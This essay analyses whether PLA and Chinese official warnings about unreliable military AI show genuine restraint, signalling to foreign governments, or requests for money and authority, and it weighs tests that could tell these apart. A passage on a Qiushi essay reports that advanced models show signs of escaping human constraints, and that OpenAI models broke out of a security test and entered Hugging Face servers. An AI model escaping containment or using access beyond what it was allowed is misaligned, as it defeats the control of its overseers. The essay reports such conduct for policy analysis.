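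Caution could also disappear while the faults remain. Kania warns that operational needs could override safety if having a human in the loop became a liability, for example because the enemy's weapons reacted faster than a person could. This would be a more worrying way for restraint to end, because the PLA would be removing the human check before the weapons were reliable enough to operate without it. An earlier survey by CSET, the Georgetown University center where Bresnick works, found that Chinese experts already often cited China's gap with the United States as a reason to accelerate research.

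### Commitment without sincerity

Lim treats PLA Daily's insistence on human command as evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment", because the newspaper prints nothing without authorization. On this reading, one can take the warnings seriously without guessing what officers believe.

A commitment can be more useful than sincerity for predicting behavior. An officer may follow the human-control rule even if he thinks it is silly, because his superiors will punish him if he doesn't. Another officer may privately distrust swarms but have no power to delay one.

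But a commitment constrains an institution only if breaking it would hurt the institution, and it is not clear how breaking this one would. Lim's keyword counts would probably show if PLA Daily dropped the phrase "the commander decides," but no Chinese court or opposition party could penalize the Central Military Commission for dropping it. The commission could also change what counts as a decision, in which case PLA Daily might keep printing the phrase even if drones picked all the targets.

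### Whether Xi wants to replace his commanders

The warnings express a commitment to the commander's role, but Xi has been removing the people who hold it. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience.

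Several analysts suspect that the PLA could use AI to compensate for some of its officers' shortcomings. Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in March 2026 that China's leadership does not fully trust the chain of command. According to The Decoder, they warned that the PLA might let AI decision systems make up for officers who lack skill and experience. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), predicted that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. AI could also help commanders without replacing them. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes AI wargames and planning tools as a substitute for the combat experience the PLA has lacked since its 1979 war with Vietnam.

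If the stronger version is right, one of the best arguments for restraint would support the opposite conclusion. The Party would keep Xi in the loop because it wants control, but for the same reason it could remove everyone between him and the weapon from the loop.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. The purges and the spending on AI have happened at the same time, but that does not show that one is meant to make up for the other. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders, and concludes that any such policy would be imposed on the PLA against its stated position. This framing is odd because the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs. If he had decided to replace commanders, he could have told it to stop calling them irreplaceable. He may not have decided, or he may find it useful to have officers to blame.

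A leader's distrust of his generals could also make the PLA slower to use decision support systems, because he may not want them acting on a computer's advice. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that centralized decision-making may inhibit the PLA's use of these systems.

Bad data is another problem. Decision support systems draw on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and Lim argues that officers frightened by the purges will make those reports too favorable. The leadership knows that false reporting happens. Disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results", and mentions of data fabrication in PLA Daily rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article that connected the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI depends on. False reports would affect targeting software much less,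 because it learns mainly from sensors. They would therefore do the most damage to decision support software, which might stand in for distrusted generals, and would give the PLA little reason to delay a missile that finds its own target.

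## The view that the warnings are meant for foreign readers

The case for restraint depends on the warnings being evidence of what Chinese officers and engineers believe, but governments also publish warnings to influence other governments. If PLA Daily prints an article about runaway drones for that reason, the article is evidence of what Beijing wants Washington to think, and it reveals very little about when a coastal brigade will get its drones.

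This reading works much better for China's diplomacy than for its military journals.

### When cheap talk carries information

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the sender, so a liar can make it as easily as an honest person. It can still be informative, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 economics paper, that how much it conveys depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

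Suppose Beijing knows how strictly it tests drone swarms, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 1 (every test anyone can think of). Washington doesn't know, and thinks every value equally likely. It wants to test exactly as strictly as Beijing does. Beijing would like Washington to be stricter than that by 0.1, because testing slows the American program. (Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants.)

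Beijing can't credibly report the exact figure. If Washington believed exact figures, Beijing would claim 0.6 when the true figure was 0.5, and Washington would learn to discount the claim. But Beijing can credibly say "lax" for figures below 0.3 and "strict" for figures above it. Washington then sets its own strictness at the average of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "lax" and 0.65 for "strict". At a true figure of 0.3, Beijing wants Washington at 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 Beijing prefers the response to "lax", and above 0.3 it prefers the response to "strict", so it has nothing to gain by lying.

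If the gap between what the two sides want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, even these two words no longer convey any information, because Beijing would say "strict" whatever the truth was and Washington would ignore it.

Nobody can measure the real gap, but it is probably wide. Yuan describes a Chinese worry that American AI could find China's land- and sea-based nuclear launchers and improve US missile defenses. A government worried about this would want the United States to slow down whether or not its own drones were well tested.

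A statement is more believable when a lying government would be reluctant to make it. James Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* describes two ways a government can make its statements more believable. It can sink costs, by spending money up front that it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to face consequences later if it breaks its word. China could sink costs by fitting every drone in the swarm with a second recall link that is hard to jam, because a government that never meant to recall its drones would rather save the money. It could tie its hands by publishing the pass mark and inviting foreign officers to watch the trials, so that everyone would know if it fielded a swarm that had failed.

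Robert Jervis drew a different distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). For Jervis, a signal, such as a diplomatic note, has only the meaning that people agree to give it, so honest and dishonest governments can send it equally well. An index is something that observers believe an actor could not easily do without the ability or intention it seems to reveal. Satellite photographs of drones flying beside jamming trucks on a test range would be an index of serious testing. Indices are usually better evidence, but Jervis warned that people manipulate them once they know someone is watching.

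### A ban that would catch hardly any weapon

China's statements at the United Nations are signals in this sense. Most of them concern the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In April 2018 China's delegation told the convention's expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban their development. In October 2019 China went further at the General Assembly and called for a legally binding agreement "to prevent automated killing by machines", as Kania reports.

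The 2018 proposal is narrower than it sounds, because its definition covers only weapons that have all five of the traits it lists. One useful test is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, hunts radars this way. A loitering munition with no radio link would have the best chance of meeting the definition.

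| Trait | What China's definition requires | Radar-hunting drone with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Yes, it carries an explosive warhead |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable: nobody guides it after launch, but a person chose when and where to launch it |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it starts | Yes, nobody can call it back |
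| Indiscriminate effect | It acts "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, it looks for particular radar signals |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software stays the same |

This is about as close as a real weapon comes to having all five traits, and it still lacks two. If it had a radio link that let an operator call off the attack, it would lack a third.

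Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon that nobody can stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already break the law of armed conflict. The ban would therefore mostly forbid weapons that are unwanted or already illegal. She connects the ban with what the PLA calls "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding constraints on China. The definition also leaves out drones that Chinese companies were exporting in 2019. The US defense secretary complained that the companies advertised these drones as fully autonomous.

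Evolution is the only trait in China's definition of autonomous weapons that some in the PLA seem to want. The August 2026 PLA Daily article on "military agents" made continued learning in combat a defining feature of such agents. But an agent that learned in unexpected ways would still fall outside China's definition if headquarters could switch it off.

In July 2022 China gave the convention a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The unacceptable ones have essentially the same five traits as before. The acceptable ones "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control" (quoted in Su and Yuan, 2023, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*), and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

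The radar-hunting drone fails that last condition because nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable. But it isn't unacceptable either, because it lacks two of the traits. The same is true of a swarm whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Many of the weapons that armies want fall between the two categories.

Analysts expect China to use that latitude. Su and Yuan think it unlikely that China will propose any limit on developing military AI, and note that its 2021 position paper never defines the "responsible" development it calls for. Stokes told a US congressional commission that China's policy was ambiguous enough to let it develop and field autonomous weapons if the technology matures (*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, 2024).

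Some of this diplomacy has little to do with weapons. A second position paper, from 2022, objects to "exclusive groups" and to the obstruction of other countries' technological development. Su and Yuan read this as worry about losing access to foreign technology. China may publish papers on responsible AI as much to loosen export controls as to slow down the Pentagon.

### Which declarations China has backed

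China endorsed the general call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not join that year's US-led political declaration, which asks for rigorous testing and for senior officials to oversee the riskiest uses. It also did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint" at the Seoul summit in September 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign. At the UN General Assembly, China abstained in December 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons. A year later it voted for one that asked governments for their views on military AI.

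China seems to like general statements and avoid detailed ones, which is roughly what the foreign-message view predicts. It may also have disliked the forum, since it often says that rules on AI belong at the UN. But it signed in The Hague, where the hosts were just as Western as in A Coruña. The United States also refused to sign in 2026, so it is hard to treat staying out as a sign of specifically Chinese bad faith.

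The latest UN conference adds little evidence. On November 21, 2026, the parties to the weapons convention failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the opponents. China was not one of the seven states that led the push for a treaty. Because two other powers were already blocking the treaty, China could have supported or opposed it without changing the outcome, so its vote would have been very weak evidence of its intentions. The parties did agree that their expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and left open whether it would be binding. Because they decide by consensus, China must at least have tolerated this.

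### What Xi agreed with Biden and Trump

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. In one sense China gave up nothing by making this promise, because Xi almost certainly wanted to keep that decision for himself anyway.

But China had been slow to make this commitment. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it, as the United States, Britain and France had already made it. The Seoul blueprint in September contained a similar commitment, and China did not endorse the document. If Beijing had thought it would give up nothing by making the commitment, it could have done so in May. It may have been holding out for something in return, such as talks on its own proposal that nuclear powers promise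 not to use nuclear weapons first, but that would still mean it thought the commitment had some value.

The 2026 talks produced less in writing. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in several ways. In one version, it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes. Two other versions were narrower. In one, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and in the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

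These versions would affect the coastal brigade very differently. The broadest could require a person to approve every truck the drones attack. The narrowest would require only that a general had ordered the operation, and the drones could then choose every truck themselves.

Voice of America reported that month that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes China's own record of the meeting as short and not much more detailed. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) quotes the Chinese account as saying that AI should be "always under human control", a broader and vaguer idea. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

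The main public evidence that Xi accepted anything about conventional weapons is a summary by an American official who was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements. Xi may well have agreed, but China could adopt a much narrower version without contradicting anything it has published. The 2024 statement is better evidence of a Chinese commitment, although it covers only nuclear weapons.

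### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, put an unusually alarming essay on its website. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), the author warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan adds, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. (Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.)

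Qing Yuan also writes in the essay that the deployment of autonomous combat platforms is accelerating and that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could easily escalate a conflict. International law does not fit such weapons well, and it is unclear who would be guilty of a war crime.

The essay's date and its subject, international cooperation, suggest that it might be a message to foreigners. It blames "individual countries" for export controls and says that the resulting distrust has made it harder to cooperate on controlling military AI. An American official could easily read that as an offer to talk about AI weapons if Washington relaxes its controls on chips.

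But on November 27, after Trump had gone home, *Qiushi*'s website reissued the opening part of the essay in Chinese. The excerpt linked to the full text, but it kept the warnings about weapons and human survival and left out the proposals for cooperation. That would be an odd way to edit a message for foreign governments. The website had also raised the theme with its readers before the summit. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a security test and entered the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026) that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong Yan blamed the incident on America's lack of attention to safety, and said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

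The journal seems more likely to have been explaining the leadership's line to Party members, with foreign readers as a welcome extra audience. Both authors build on a speech Xi gave in July.

Even if every word of the essay is sincere, it gives little indication of what the PLA will field. Qing Yuan never mentions the PLA, doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and asks only for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons.

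### Whether the military writing has the same audience

China wrote its UN papers for foreigners, but most of the cautionary writing is in Chinese-language technical journals. Complaints from the Dalian Naval Academy that military data exists only on paper don't make China look responsible, and they give the Pentagon no reason to slow down. Beijing could want to look weak so that its rivals relax, though nothing an engineer wrote could disprove that. The February 2025 restrictions on publishing military information online also make little sense if Beijing wants foreigners to read about its testing problems.

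Someone who thinks the warnings are meant for foreign readers can concede that those in the journals are not, but argue that those in PLA Daily are. The newspaper publishes nothing without authorization, and its editors know that foreigners monitor it, because newspapers in Hong Kong and Malaysia report its warnings about AI. In Jervis's terms, an engineer's complaint in a missile journal is close to an index, while a PLA Daily article on the same fault is closer to a signal, because the people who approved it could expect foreign analysts to read it.

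This is a fair reason to trust the newspaper less than the journals, but it doesn't show that the newspaper writes for foreigners. On November 25, six days after Xi met Trump, PLA Daily ran Zhang Xicheng's argument that the PLA has no choice but to race toward intelligentized war. An editor who wanted to reassure Washington that week could have held the article back. (Beijing might want to look strong as well as careful, but it is hard to see how anyone could then read a fielding standard from the mixture.)

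China also has easier ways to reach foreigners than its military press. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, spoke at a lecture that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute gave at Tsinghua University in mid-2026. He argued that China and the United States should lead in making rules on military AI instead of waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Chinese and American experts also hold unofficial talks, some of which have covered testing.

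### Can a position taken for show become binding?

China's UN position could matter even if its diplomats adopted it only for appearances. A promise ties a government's hands, in Fearon's sense, only if someone will punish the government for breaking it. Foreign governments can do that to some extent, even if nobody at home can. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited in Jurist, counts 98 states that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. Many are developing countries whose support China wants, and they would notice if it fielded the kind of weapon it had called unacceptable.

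There is some precedent for this. Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Social States*, a 2008 book about China in international institutions, that concern for its image helped persuade China to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, although the treaty threatened to hold back its nuclear modernization. But seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while no instrument can detect from abroad whether an officer approved a drone's target or the drone chose it. A government that cares about its image therefore has much less to fear from breaking a promise about human approval.

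The 2018 definition was so narrow that it left almost everything the PLA might want out of the proposed ban. This suggests that Beijing gives its own words some weight, since it could otherwise have endorsed a sweeping ban and ignored it. The definition is therefore a better guide to Chinese policy than the slogan about banning killer robots, and it indicates that Beijing wanted to keep its options open.

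The 2022 paper is more useful to other countries. When the convention's experts start drafting in 2027, a delegate could propose China's own condition that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. China would then have to accept a rule that a swarm could break if its communications were jammed, or explain why it no longer wants that rule.

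## The view that the warnings are requests for money and authority

On this view, warnings about unreliable AI are largely requests for money or authority. Engineers who publish in *Tactical Missile Technology* are unlikely to influence Washington, but they might influence the officials in Beijing who pay for their research. A laboratory that tests drone swarms can expect more money if those officials believe that swarms are hard to test. It might also gain authority, such as the right to decide when a swarm is ready for the coastal brigade.

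The economist William Niskanen gave a general version of this argument in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the heads of government bureaus want bigger budgets, and noted that they know much more about their work than the politicians who fund it. Similarly, the Central Military Commission has to ask specialists how often jamming defeats a swarm, and those specialists may also get the contract to fix the problem.

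Analysts of Chinese writing on AI do not seem to have developed this idea at length. It appears mostly as a caveat, and some analysts leave it out. Bresnick, for example, does not mention in his survey's caveats that the Chinese authors may want funding. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer, comes closer, but he writes about PLA self-criticism in general. For AI, the argument therefore depends mainly on who employs the authors and what they recommend.

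### What the authors' employers would gain

PLA and defense-industry authors wrote 36 of the 59 papers in Bresnick's survey, so their employers could often expect to do some of the research the papers recommend. Authors at civilian universities may also have an interest in the recommendations, since universities compete for research grants too.

The National University of Defense Technology heads Bresnick's list of affiliations with 14, followed by the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering with six and a CETC laboratory for data links with five. These are probably counts of authors, not papers, because the five defense-industry institutes on the list total 23, while the whole industry contributed only 16 papers. The university may therefore have produced far fewer than 14 of the papers.

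Many of the recommendations are for things that such institutes build or run. Besides test sites and shared datasets, authors ask for simulation tools, new organizations to write industry standards, and testing standards for technologies ranging from drone swarms to brain-computer interfaces. Some of the technical remedies look like a list of fashionable technologies. One paper proposes blockchain to stop enemies from tampering with data, and another predicts that quantum computing will help combine data from many sensors.

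Authors at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. We would expect them to err in that direction if they wanted money. Most of the authors Bresnick studied also think that the United States is ahead, while some American officials fear that China is. Both beliefs are useful to people who want a larger budget. A Chinese commentator whom Dong quotes accuses the West of exaggerating military capabilities when it wants funds. But secrecy could also lead people on each side to believe that the other is ahead, because they see their own side's failures and mostly hear about the other's successes.

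Some recommendations are hard to explain as requests for money. The Dalian Naval Academy authors who complained about paper records, for example, suggested working with commercial data companies, partly because this would reduce the military's costs.

A recommendation also isn't necessarily a request for money or authority. Researchers in most fields end their papers by calling for more research, and publishing a journal article is not the same as applying for a grant. Bresnick's survey doesn't show which officials read these papers or whether any of the authors later received money for what they proposed.

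### The sensor lobbyist who was probably right

Guo Yuansheng, a vice chairman of the China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance, is the clearest case of an author with something to gain. In a January 2020 article that Bresnick cites, Guo wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones. He expected American restrictions to make it "impossible" for Chinese companies to obtain the most advanced technology, and called for an industrial policy to fund companies developing semiconductors, ceramics and other materials for sensors.

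That July, Guo made a more detailed request in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2020), in a series about the coming Five-Year Plan. He said the industry was short of people, money, technology, markets and attention. He wanted dedicated funding, tax relief and help with market access, like the support the government already gave to chips and displays. He also complained that buyers chose much more expensive foreign sensors to avoid blame if something went wrong.

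Five years later, in a June 2025 speech that the same newspaper reported, he again asked for more policy support and argued that neglecting sensors would now hold back AI as well. He added that the US government had budgeted $6.9 billion a year for sensor research since 2010.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2023) offered 476 million yuan for 35 research tasks on smart sensors under the Five-Year Plan that Guo had hoped to influence. There is no evidence that his lobbying caused this, and American export controls would have made sensors an obvious priority without him.

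Guo's criticism also seems to have been correct. In August 2026, China Electronics News reported that domestic companies supplied less than 15 percent of China's industrial-grade MEMS sensors (tiny sensors built on silicon chips). The newspaper serves the electronics industry, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the figure is specific.

Self-interest can make a warning weaker evidence without making it worthless. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that jamming defeats a swarm. An engineer with nothing to gain would warn him 90 percent of the time if it does and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't, so the warning should raise the official's estimate to 90 percent. Another engineer, who wants a new test range, would warn him 90 percent of the time if it does and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, so that warning should raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

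Guo's case is even less useful for predicting how the PLA will field weapons. His newspaper article and speech are about civilian industry. Although he thinks Chinese sensors need to improve, he wants customers to be more willing to buy them now.

### A standards institute asks for standards

*Research on the Standard System Framework of Intelligent Weaponry* (Xu Chenhua, 2020) proposed a set of standards for intelligent weapons and recommended which to develop. Xu worked for the standardization research center of CETC, a large defense company, and for the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology. If the PLA decided it urgently needed such standards, the CETC center would be well placed to write them.

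This matters for Bresnick's findings because he cites Xu's paper in nine of his notes, seven of them in the sections on standards and testing. It is his only source for the claim that the standardization of intelligent weapons is still at an early stage, and one of several for the complaint that China lacks standards for testing them. Xu is unlikely to have invented the problem, because other authors make similar complaints about particular technologies, such as unmanned boats. But Xu's employer writes standards, and Xu's paper is some of the best evidence that China lacks them.

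Xu argues for standards because they regulate how developers build weapons and because they help China seize the "technical high ground". The second reason has little to do with safety. For example, a company that writes the standard for how drones in a swarm exchange data can base it on its own radio links, so its competitors have to redesign theirs.

CETC also makes swarms, including the Atlas system it demonstrated in 2026. It could write a test that its own swarm passes easily, or a very demanding one if it thought its competitors would fail. Outsiders can't tell which it has done without seeing the test.

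Xu's introduction says that intelligent weapons should eventually fight without direct human control while still working closely with people. Xu wants better standards partly to reach that goal, and does not present them as a way to keep weapons under closer control.

### Why hardly anyone asks for a delay

Bresnick describes no recommendations to postpone fielding. He did not count such recommendations, so the 59 papers could contain one, but the closest examples he gives are mild. Ma Zhixuan, writing about how the US military finds and strikes targets, urged caution in applying AI. Du Jin, in a paper on crimes involving AI weapons, called for restrictions on deploying military AI but also recommended setting up organizations to write industry standards.

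Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, found a similar mixture in more recent PLA commentary. Warnings against relying too much on automated decisions appeared alongside calls for more autonomy and deeper use of AI in operations.

The funding view explains this quite well. An institute that wants a research program needs its problem to be serious enough to fund, but not so serious that the PLA cancels the weapon. It will therefore tend to say that the swarm is unreliable and that the institute knows how to fix it. Laboratories have no similar incentive to argue for delay, because they aren't paid to keep drones in storage.

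But sincere engineers might write the same way. People who choose to work on drone swarms usually think they can make them work. A PLA researcher who wanted a delay might also be afraid to say so while Xi was telling the force to speed up intelligentization. The absence of requests for delay is therefore better evidence of what authors feel able to recommend than of why they write.

Asking for money dishonestly is also risky. In March 2026 a Chinese court sentenced Tan Ruisong, the former chairman of the state aircraft maker AVIC, to death with a two-year reprieve for corruption. According to Morris and colleagues, official statements said he had used project contracts, among other things, for private gain. That month the Chinese Academy of Engineering also removed three defense scientists from its roster, including one associated with missile guidance. Investigations like these may discourage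 institutes from inventing problems. They may also make engineers more reluctant to admit that a weapon doesn't work after they have spent the money on it.

### What a new test range would change

If the institutes get their money and build a range where they can jam a swarm's radio link, the fielding standard could become stricter even if nobody changes the written rule. Suppose the rule requires the coastal brigade's swarm to recognize 95 percent of trucks under jamming. If testers can afford only 20 trucks, the swarm has to recognize 19, and a swarm with a true recognition rate of only 85 percent would still pass about 18 percent of the time. If the new range let them test that swarm on 200 trucks, it would have to recognize 190, and its chance of passing would be less than one in 10,000.

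But the range could also bring the swarm to the brigade sooner. If the PLA already insisted on testing 200 trucks and could test only ten a month, the trials would take 20 months. With a range that handled 100 a month, they would take two, and the brigade would get its drones a year and a half earlier under the same standard.

Which of these happens depends on whether the PLA now fields weapons without enough trials or delays them until the trials are done. The complaints about cost in Bresnick's survey suggest that some trials don't take place, but they don't show whether the PLA delays the weapons as a result.

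The test range would make little difference if senior officers could field a swarm that had failed its tests. Testers would need the authority to stop them. An institute that asked for this authority would be asking for a stricter standard, even if it only wanted to become more important. That kind of self-interest would be the most useful for safety. Bresnick reports no request or proposal for a testing body that could overrule a commander.

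### How the PLA uses criticism of itself

The PLA criticizes itself on many subjects besides AI. Since 2006 its newspapers have repeated the slogan "Two Incompatibles", which means the force is not modern enough to win a high-technology war and not capable enough to carry out its other missions. In *The “Two Incompatibles” and PLA Self-Assessments of Military Capability*, Blasko (2013) says the slogan is meant to motivate the troops, and that officials may also use it to justify larger defense budgets.

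More money does not necessarily end the complaints. Blasko (2008) noted in *The Pentagon-PLA Disconnect* that China's announced defense budget had more than quadrupled since 1998, yet the PLA still saw itself as short of funds. Equipment and salaries had also become more expensive, so the complaint may have been sincere.

The best evidence that criticism leads to action concerns training. A slogan from 2015, the "Five Incapables", refers to some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Blasko (2019) reports in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* that the army used the slogan to justify 17 large exercises in 2016, and that in the summer of 2018 all four services trained senior officers to overcome the problem. The slogan was still in use in 2023, according to a report that Taipei Times (2023)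 summarized, so the exercises evidently hadn't solved the problem.

Blasko also reports that by early 2015 some units were putting on a "problem show" to impress superiors who rewarded them for finding faults. The problems they reported were often the same ones they had found in earlier training. AI laboratories could respond to incentives in the same way.

Open requests for money are easier to recognize. In 2016 a senior political officer in China's South Sea Fleet said that naval researchers had made breakthroughs and now needed the government's "determination and investment". Blasko calls this a "blatant call for greater funding". He still treats the PLA's criticisms as mostly real, because they describe the kind of practical problems any force has with new equipment.

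The comparison with AI is imperfect. Blasko traces the slogans to the chairmen of the Central Military Commission, who use them to demand more effort from the troops. The engineers in Bresnick's survey are much lower in the hierarchy and have more reason to ask for resources than to demand effort, so their warnings are probably closer to the naval officer's appeal than to the "Five Incapables".

Blasko's examples also suggest that the PLA can complain about a problem and still go ahead before solving it. The PLA sometimes sent units new equipment unexpectedly, before they had manuals or anyone who could operate and maintain it. This doesn't show that anyone had skipped tests of the equipment itself. In *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, Blasko and Gunnell sensibly recommend comparing the PLA's criticism of itself with what it does, and with what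 it could do but chooses not to.

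## Which observations would tell the three views apart

Comparing the PLA's criticism of itself with its conduct, as Blasko and Gunnell recommend, helps only where the three views predict different things. An observation favors one view over another only if it is more probable under that view. Heuer gives the example of a fever in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause a fever.

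PLA Daily's articles from the spring of 2026 don't help tell the three views apart, and another warning like them wouldn't either. In April the newspaper called it "inevitable" that the PLA would embrace AI, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. In May it warned that personnel might not be trained well enough to operate new weapons, and in June that AI flatters its users. All three articles could have come from an institution that sincerely worried about AI, one that wanted to impress foreigners, or one whose laboratories wanted money.

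Heuer recommends taking one piece of evidence at a time and asking how probable it would be if each explanation were true. He also advises analysts to try to disprove explanations, because evidence that fits the one they favor usually fits the others too.

### Eight tests

| Test | Restraint predicts | A message abroad predicts | A bid for resources predicts | Visible in open sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
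| Chinese and English texts | Similar warnings in both, with more detail in Chinese | Stronger or more frequent warnings in English | Most warnings in Chinese, where officials with budgets will read them | Yes |
| What authors ask for | Delay, or limits on use | Limits on every country, especially the United States | Money, test sites or authority | Yes |
| Timing of warnings | After failed trials or accidents | Before summits and UN meetings | Before budgets and Five-Year Plans | Partly: outsiders can date the articles, but rarely the trials |
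| Test thresholds in contracts | Demanding thresholds that match the published worries | No connection with the warnings | Contracts for research and test ranges | Partly |
| A program halted for unreliability | Sometimes | Hardly ever, except for show | Occasionally, with more research money afterward | Rarely |
| Autonomy allowed in exercises | Narrow, and wider only after successful tests | As wide as commanders find useful | No clear prediction | Rarely: footage doesn't show who approved the targets |
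| Reaction to an accident | Units stop using similar weapons until engineers find the fault | Reassuring statements and little change in units | A new research program, while units keep the weapons | Rarely |
| Acceptance of inspection | Possible, though secrecy may prevent it | Very unlikely, apart from staged visits | No clear prediction | Yes, if someone proposes it |

The tests most directly relevant to fielding are about what units and testers do, but they are harder to run than tests about what people write.

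A warning that appears only in English would be strong evidence for the foreign-message view, but one that appears only in Chinese is just mild evidence against it. In January 2025 PLA Daily gave a full page to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng about war and artificial general intelligence. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026) says that a newsletter briefly noted the article that March, and that the first partial translation, which contained errors, appeared a year after the original. Beijing could have published its own translation if it had wanted Americans to read the article. But foreign intelligence services employ people who read Chinese, and a government might prefer foreigners to think they have overheard its message.

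Authors may also ask for things that none of the three views clearly predicts. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) reports the May 2026 article's complaints of limited trust in new systems and poor coordination between operators and technology. The PLA had already begun to distribute the equipment, so these complaints can't be requests to keep weapons out of units until they work, and they aren't obviously requests for a laboratory either.

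The timing of warnings is easy to misread because relevant meetings are frequent. Suppose there are five relevant summits and UN sessions in a year, and an analyst counts warnings in the three weeks before each. Those windows cover 15 of the 52 weeks, so if 12 warnings were scattered at random, three or four would fall inside them. To conclude that warnings are timed to meetings, the analyst would need to find many more than that and check that PLA Daily wasn't publishing more about AI in general in those weeks.

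Procurement notices are more promising, since some contain numerical requirements. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposal, the notices in which the PLA invites companies to bid. Some specified surveillance cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, or cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 percent accuracy. A notice for drones could likewise specify a recognition rate and the conditions under which the drone must achieve it. The most informative test would compare notices for the same kind of drone from before and after engineers published a warning about jamming. If the later notices added a jamming test, someone with control over spending had probably taken the problem seriously.

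The existence of a testing rule is much less informative. Xi signed a regulation on equipment testing in February 2022 (Grevatt 2022), but a government might issue one whichever of the three views is correct.

A halted program looks like the best test, provided we know why it stopped. Many senior officers and defense executives are under investigation, so the PLA might stop a drone program because its sponsor has been imprisoned. It might also stop one because money ran out or because it found a better drone.

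### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented only to show how much different kinds of evidence can matter. Each view starts with a probability of one third.

| | Restraint | Message abroad | Bid for resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the PLA fields strictly | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of another warning article | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the view after the article | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.308 |
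| Chance of a program halted after failed reliability tests | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the view after the halt | 0.714 | 0.071 | 0.214 |

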